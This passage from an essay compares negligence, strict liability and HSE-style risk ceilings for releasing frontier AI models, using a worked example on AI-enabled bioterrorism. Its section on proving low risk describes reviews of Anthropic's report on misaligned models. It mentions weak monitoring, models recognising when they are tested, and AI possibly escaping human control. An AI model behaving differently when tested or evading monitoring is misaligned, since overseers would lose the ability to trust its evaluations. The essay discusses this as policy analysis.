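| Yearly chance of the smaller accident | Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion |

Weil would reduce the award if the measures that prevent the smaller accident did little to prevent the catastrophe. Otherwise developers might avoid embarrassing small accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk almost unchanged. In this simplified version, if those measures removed only half as much of the larger risk, the $1 billion award would fall to $500 million.

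The proposal would give developers a reason to care about disasters they could never pay for, but the table shows two weaknesses. First, when smaller accidents are rare, the award may become too large to collect, and Weil accepts that the scheme would not work well if a catastrophe might come without warning. Second, the award depends on the probability of the catastrophe, a figure that nobody can support in a negligence case, and a tenfold error in an expert's estimate would produce a tenfold error in the award.

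American law is a further obstacle. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that has not happened. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in the example they are 50 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, and would also have legislatures require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer that a model was safe enough before training or releasing it.

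Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, proposes a simpler kind of strict liability. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs with abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, because some risk to computer systems remains after every precaution. Porcaro would consider making both the company that hosts a model and the person using it liable for the full damage. Judges and juries would then no longer need to study cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required.

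As Porcaro acknowledges, courts have traditionally kept this category for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, and most hacking causes financial loss. The Hugging Face breach is also a weaker example than it seems, because Porcaro describes a model tested with few safeguards. Better precautions might well have prevented the breach, and ordinary negligence law could cover such a case.

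Strict liability would not avoid the argument about foreseeability either. Under the usual American test, an activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. The activity must also be uncommon, which will be harder to show as more companies build powerful models. Ramakrishnan adds that courts generally apply this kind of strict liability to those who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them.

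In 2024 the American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, began a project to guide judges on civil liability for AI. It chose Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, to lead the work. The Institute is writing Principles, a form it uses where there is too little settled law to restate. Like the Restatements, the Principles will not bind any court, but a state court with no AI precedents may well follow them.

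### Why developers may prefer not to know

Developers' own research helps make harms foreseeable, which adds to Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages such research. A developer can offer careful tests as evidence of reasonable care, but the same tests may show that it knew of the danger and may expose it to punitive as well as compensatory damages.

Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test their products and report dangers. American frontier developers face much weaker requirements, because the new state laws largely let them decide which dangers to look for.

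Strict liability would only partly solve the problem. A claimant could win without evidence of carelessness, but such evidence would still increase the jury's award. Evidence that the model caused the harm would be even more damaging to the developer than under negligence, because the developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

Liability could influence how companies release models. If a criminal uses a model through the developer's own service, the developer may have a record of it, but if the developer has published the model's weights, victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to choose the release that is harder to trace, even if it is also more dangerous. Under negligence, a court could hold that publishing the weights was itself careless, which gives the developer some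 reason not to publish them. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability provides no such deterrent.

In principle, ignorance is not a defence, because courts ask what a reasonable developer ought to have known. But a claimant has to show what a proper investigation would have found, which is difficult if nobody has carried one out. A court might also expect more of an AI developer that investigates more thoroughly than its competitors, as the judges in *Baker* expected more of Pretty Polly.

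## Both tests applied to the release of a frontier model

Biological attack is one of the few AI dangers for which researchers have published yearly probabilities. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if large language models had particular abilities, and if companies and governments adopted particular safeguards.

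The median expert put the baseline chance at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4%. On these figures, the new abilities add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the safeguards and screening together remove 1.1 of those points.

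*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures using historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because both rely on expert opinion.

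There is also some reason to doubt the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. The generalists predicted its results more accurately than the virologists and biosecurity experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak in 2028. They also thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit from using a model, the chance of an outbreak would be only twice as high. It is therefore worth doing every calculation twice, once with the experts' probabilities and once with probabilities a hundred times lower.

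### What the safeguards are worth

Suppose that one company is about to release the only model with these abilities, so it alone is responsible for the added 1.2 points. It could filter out dangerous biology questions, check who its users are and protect the model's weights from theft. Assume that these safeguards would together remove 1 point of the added risk. That is generous, because part of the reduction in the survey came from DNA screening, which a developer does not control. If each death counts as $2 million, roughly HSE's figure, and an epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people, the safeguards are worth

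1% × 100,000 × $2 million = $2 billion a year

Under the Hand formula, the company is negligent if it omits safeguards that cost less than the expected harm they would prevent. HSE would multiply that benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing it with their cost.

| The most the company might have to spend each year | Experts' probabilities | 100 times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | $2 billion | $20 million |
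| Disproportion factor of 2 | $4 billion | $40 million |
| Disproportion factor of 10 | $20 billion | $200 million |

Suppose the full set of safeguards costs $100 million a year. With the experts' probabilities, the company must adopt them under all three tests. With the lower probabilities, it must adopt them only if the factor is 10. But if a $10 million filter would achieve nine-tenths of the risk reduction, the company must install the filter under all three tests with either set of probabilities.

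With a cheap filter available, the result also depends on whether the safeguards are assessed marginally or as a package. Once the filter is in place, the other safeguards cost $90 million and remove a tenth of a percentage point of risk. At the lower probabilities that reduction is worth $2 million, or $20 million at a factor of 10, so on a marginal comparison the company can stop at the filter. HSE instead compares the whole package with the present situation, and the package's $100 million cost is within the $200 million allowed.

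A court could decide most cases without choosing between the two columns. An epidemic of this size does $200 billion of damage, so spending $100 million a year is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of one by at least 1 in 2,000. At a factor of 10, a reduction of 1 in 20,000 is enough. An expert may be able to say that the safeguards reduce the chance by more than that without knowing how much more.

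All these figures probably understate the loss. The survey asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and some would kill far more. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the added risk at 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion, which implies an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and $8.3 million per death. Using those two averages would make every amount in the table almost sixty times larger, which would offset much of the hundredfold cut in probability. HSE also lets analysts count the avoided cost of emergency measures such as evacuation. In an epidemic, the equivalent would include closing schools and businesses.

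### Comparing the risk with a ceiling

None of this determines whether the company may release the model at all. For that, HSE would look at the size of the risk, but its limits on individual risk don't settle the question. The model adds 1,200 expected deaths a year among about eight billion people, so the average person's added annual risk is about 1 in 7 million, and HSE regards anything below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

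Its limit on societal risk leads to a very different answer. The chance of an accident at a single industrial site that kills 50 or more people may not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. Extended to 100,000 deaths, that limit becomes 1 in 10 million a year with a slope of −1 and 1 in 20 billion with a slope of −2. The table adds a ceiling modelled on the American nuclear safety goals, under which AI could increase the existing 0.3% risk by no more than a thousandth.

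| Ceiling | Highest yearly chance allowed | Added risk at experts' probabilities (1 in 83) | Added risk 100 times lower (1 in 8,300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's 50-death limit as it stands | 1 in 5,000 | 60 times too high | Within the limit |
| A thousandth of the existing risk | 1 in 333,000 | 4,000 times too high | 40 times too high |
| HSE's limit at 100,000 deaths, slope −1 | 1 in 10 million | 120,000 times too high | 1,200 times too high |
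| HSE's limit at 100,000 deaths, slope −2 | 1 in 20 billion | 240 million times too high | 2.4 million times too high |

At the experts' probabilities, the safeguards would not bring the model under any of these limits. The remaining added risk would be 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500, which is ten times the most lenient limit. At the lower probabilities, it would be 1 in 50,000, which is well within the 50-death limit but 200 times too high for the same limit extended with a slope of −1.

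The one favourable result in the table could easily change, because the 50-death limit covers every event that kills at least 50 people, while the survey counted only those that kill more than 100,000. If AI added an equal chance of smaller attacks that killed at least 50, the total at the lower probabilities would be about 1 in 4,200 before safeguards, which is over the limit.

Across a hundredfold range of probability, therefore, the company should install cheap and effective safeguards, and its risk far exceeds HSE's limit as extended to 100,000 deaths. Expensive safeguards are justified only if the disproportion factor is high, and whether the risk exceeds the unextended limit depends on which probability in the range is used.

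The extended limit is also too strict for anyone to show that they meet it. In Ord and colleagues' example, the possibility of a flawed safety argument alone added 1 in a million to the estimated risk, ten times what even the −1 slope allows.

### Delay and lost benefits

Suppose the safeguards will be ready three months after the model is. If the company releases the model immediately, the expected loss from three months without safeguards is $500 million, based on the experts' probabilities. Whether the company should wait depends partly on whether it would lose sales permanently or only delay them.

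HSE makes the same distinction for oil platforms. Oil left in the field while engineers fit a safety measure can still be sold afterwards, so the operator can count only the interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs. If a model will earn $12 billion over twelve months whenever the company releases it, a three-month delay costs about $105 million in interest at 3.5% a year, and under the Hand formula the company must wait. If a rival's product will replace the model on a fixed date, the delay costs $3 billion in lost sales. The company then has to wait only if the disproportion factor is 10, which raises the permitted cost to $5 billion. At the lower probabilities, it need not wait in either case.

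AI developers would usually say that their sales are lost, since models go out of date quickly. But HSE expects an operator that relies on lost production to show that it could not have scheduled the work for planned downtime. By analogy, a developer should have to explain why it did not build the safeguards while it was training the model.

Never releasing the model is harder to treat as a precaution, because courts and HSE are reluctant to ask whether an activity should go ahead at all. A ceiling on risk avoids this difficulty because the company's lost sales are irrelevant if the risk is above it.

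The tests conflict directly over losses that safeguards impose on people outside the company. Suppose the safeguards also obstruct legitimate researchers and so cost the public $3 billion a year in delayed medical work. An American court could add this to the company's own $100 million and conclude that the safeguards cost more than the $2 billion of harm they prevent. HSE counts only the company's costs, so it would still compare $100 million with $2 billion and require the safeguards.

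HSE's rule ignores what the public loses when a safeguard is added. This works well enough for a chemical plant, because few outsiders lose anything when the plant fits another valve. But a general-purpose model may have hundreds of millions of users, and ignoring their losses could lead a regulator to require safeguards that do more harm than good. The American approach counts these losses, but the benefits are as speculative as the risks, and the company that estimates them profits from a high figure. A regulator could reasonably count public losses only when someone other than the developer has estimated them.

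### Five developers and one world

In practice, competitors soon match any developer's model. If five companies offer equally capable models, someone has to decide how to divide the 1.2 points among them. An equal split gives each company 0.24 points, or about 1 in 420 a year, which is still twelve times HSE's 50-death limit. If each company is instead responsible only for the risk its model adds to that from models already available, the first is responsible for nearly all of it and the fifth for almost none. Companies that point to their competitors' models are relying on the second method.

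The equal split makes the limit easier to meet as the number of companies grows, even though it looks fairer. If a hundred companies offered such models and the total risk stayed the same, each company's share would be 1 in 8,300 and all of them would meet the 50-death limit. HSE's limit for industrial sites has the same property. It matters less there because each chemical plant mainly endangers its own neighbours, whereas every frontier model endangers the same eight billion people.

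A ceiling for AI therefore has to apply to the industry as a whole. A regulator could then divide it among companies. Split equally, a ceiling of 1 in 5,000 would allow five companies 1 in 25,000 each. If a sixth company arrived, the others would have to reduce their risk to 1 in 30,000 or persuade the regulator to give the newcomer a smaller share. Dividing the ceiling would be contentious, but it would at least make each company's allowance explicit.

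Cost comparisons do not require dividing the risk, but their results still depend on the number of developers. If five companies each spend $100 million, they spend $500 million in total to obtain the same $2 billion benefit. At the lower probabilities, that total exceeds the $200 million that a factor of 10 allows, even though one company's spending would be within the limit.

It is also unclear whether HSE's figure applies to frontier AI. The figure comes from a judgement by ministers about Canvey Island, an existing industrial area whose plants would have been costly to move. Nobody has made a similar judgement about frontier AI. Extending the limit to 100,000 deaths multiplies the death toll by 2,000 and assumes that people's tolerance of risk continues along a straight line on a graph. The survey's baseline risk is already 30,000 times higher than the limit on that line, though this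 risk comes from every laboratory and would-be attacker in the world rather than from one site.

These differences make HSE's limit a poor source for an exact AI ceiling, but it is still relevant. Someone who wants to allow a 1-in-5,000 chance of 100,000 deaths from AI needs to explain why AI should have so much more latitude than a chemical site, and its benefits would have to be a large part of the explanation.

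### Can a developer prove that its risk is low?

The most detailed public attempt so far is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In one section, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, is unlikely. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that any catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

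Words like these are difficult to compare with a limit of 1 in 5,000, because fair readings of them can fall on either side of it. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, which leaves a 1 in 250 chance of unmitigated harm, well over the limit. Another might take them to mean 1 in 2,000 and 75%, which leaves a 1 in 8,000 chance, under the limit.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

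Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models in July was low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

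The reason the two tests agree matters as much as the agreement. If a model is safe because it is weak, its successor may not be safe, and Anthropic would need a new argument just when the old one failed. Anthropic itself acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also acknowledges that its models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour during an evaluation weaker evidence.

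METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on another part of Anthropic's previous report, about models automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report.

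It is unclear how a court would treat this kind of evidence. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, an employer has to prove, but only on the balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more. A reviewer's best guess that the risk is low does not show this, and METR's doubts about monitoring suggest that Anthropic could have done more.

The balance of probabilities is also the wrong standard for judging compliance with a risk ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 5,000 a year, and there is a 60% chance that the true yearly risk is 1 in a million and a 40% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The risk is probably below the ceiling, so the developer would win on the balance of probabilities. Yet the overall chance of disaster is about 1 in 2,500 a year, twice what the ceiling allows. A developer should therefore have to prove that the risk is acceptable after accounting for the chance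 that its own assessment is wrong.

Secrecy makes any such proof harder to check. Anthropic gave METR much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not examine much of the basis for them.

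Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She also writes that companies' claims are too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove. She wants developers and outside investigators to produce and publish far more concrete evidence before anyone writes standards. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists who do not profit from faster development could help decide how much safety to require.

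A regulator could meet part of this need in private, as HSE's inspectors do when they look at a company's confidential designs. That might be enough to decide whether one model can be released, but it would not give the rest of the industry a standard to follow. The public would also have to trust the regulator's judgement in a field with very little established science.

### What safety engineers would add

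Developers increasingly plan to present their evidence as safety cases. *Safety Cases* (2024), which many later proposals cite, lists sixteen arguments a safety case could include, such as that the developer can monitor the model well enough to catch dangerous behaviour. It rates each argument for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none gets the highest rating on all three.

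*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries without its most important features. British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965. They start writing one when design begins and keep revising it until the plant closes. AI researchers concentrate on the moment of release, and tend to conclude that a model is safe because nobody found a serious problem in testing.

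No other dangerous industry would accept testing alone as evidence of safety. An aircraft is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its development. Engineers do test how parts withstand bird strikes, for example, but such tests are only one step in the argument that the aircraft is safe.

Feakins and colleagues recommend that developers first list the events that could cause harm, then remove each danger where they can, reduce it where they cannot, and record what remains and who accepted it. For biological weapons, a developer might first ask whether it can leave dangerous material out of the training data. It probably cannot remove everything, so it also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect too, so it adds further guardrails and documents the remaining risk. The developer uses a hazard log to track each danger and the work still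 to be done on it.

A log of this kind might have helped with a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August. The commentary on its risk report describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests, in this case about chemical and biological weapons. A safeguard that failed completely for eleven months of the year would provide only about $170 million of the $2 billion benefit in the worked example. Testing the model before release would not reveal such a failure, because the fault is in how the company runs its safeguards.

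The engineers' advice is less helpful for misalignment because AI developers often do not know which training choices make a model trustworthy, whereas aircraft designers know fairly well which choices make a wing stronger. A record of training choices shows that the developer was careful but may not show that the model is safe. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from other industries may work poorly for such uncertain systems.

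ALARP fails when the potential loss is infinite, just as the Hand formula does. They suggest that a company could stop adding safeguards once the cost was grossly disproportionate, but no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss. Somebody has to put a finite value on the loss, or set a ceiling on its probability, before a company can use ALARP to decide when to stop.

### A combined rule

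A legislature could combine these pieces by setting a fixed ceiling on the added risk from all frontier models and, below that ceiling, requiring each developer to adopt every safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. The developer would have to prove that it met both requirements. If nobody could credibly estimate the risk, officials would assume a bad but plausible outcome, much as HSE does, and restrict the release accordingly.

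If the ceiling were a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the company in the example could not release its model to the public at the experts' probabilities, even with all its safeguards. At the lower probabilities it could, but it would have to buy the full $100 million package if the regulator applied a factor of 10. If officials could not tell which probabilities were closer to the truth, they might let the company supply only approved laboratories at first and widen access as evidence came in.

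Restricted release is a useful precaution because it can produce some of the missing evidence. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If developers had to report how many people tried, how far they got and which safeguard stopped them, regulators could compare those reports with the developers' predictions, much as nuclear inspectors learn from pump failures.

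The precautionary part of the rule needs the most careful drafting. If a missing estimate led to lenient treatment, a developer who expected a bad estimate would prefer not to make one. When no estimate exists, the restrictions should therefore be at least as strict as those for the high end of the plausible range. Opponents of a model should in turn have to explain coherently how it could cause the harm, as the German constitutional court required of the woman who wanted to limit the collider. They can easily do this for biological weapons.

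Many people will object that such a rule treats guesses as measurements. HSE's sensitivity checks deal with inputs that may be wrong by a factor of three or ten, not a hundred, and a developer that wants to release a model can look for an expert who gives a lower estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, still records opinions, but it asks about harm under specific scenarios of AI progress, which helps to separate the added risk from the background risk.

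However, a company that releases a model accepts some probability of disaster even if it refuses to estimate one. Rough estimates can also be useful, since the $10 million filter passes the cost comparison at every probability considered here. This argument supports the cost comparison better than it supports the ceiling, where a hundredfold error can reverse the result. Officials could reduce that problem by using the high end of the credible estimates, but they would then block some safe models.

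Blocking a safe model can lead to deaths that the model would have prevented. Suppose the model would help scientists develop vaccines and so reduce the existing 0.3% risk by a tenth, or 0.03 percentage points. At the experts' probabilities, the model with safeguards adds 0.2 points, so releasing it still increases the total risk. At the lower probabilities, it adds only 0.002 points and so would prevent fifteen times as many epidemics as it caused, but HSE's extended limit would still forbid its release.

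The ceiling should apply to the net change in the same kind of risk. Near a chemical plant, the people who benefit and the people in danger are often different, so a regulator should hesitate to offset one group's danger with the other's benefit. This concern is weaker for epidemics, which threaten everyone, including the people a new vaccine would save. Profits and convenience should not count in this calculation, because the ceiling would not limit risk if any large enough benefit could override it. Giving vaccine researchers access to abilities that the public does not have would also preserve much of the benefit.

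The remaining objection is that nobody has agreed on a ceiling, and no government has the authority to set one for the whole world. A country can control the models sold or built within its borders, but its people can still catch a disease that began with a model released elsewhere. The highest of the four ceilings in the table is four million times the lowest, and engineering cannot show which is right.

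HSE published figures before there was agreement on them, and partly gave way when a public inquiry argued for a stricter one. California and New York have already defined how severe harm from AI must be to count as a catastrophe, and their laws lack only the yearly probability they would tolerate. If they added one, elected officials would make in public a decision that a few executives now make in private. They would not need to begin with the strictest figure, because at the experts' probabilities the model exceeds every ceiling in the table. Even a limit of 1 in 5,000 would be enough to stop its general release.
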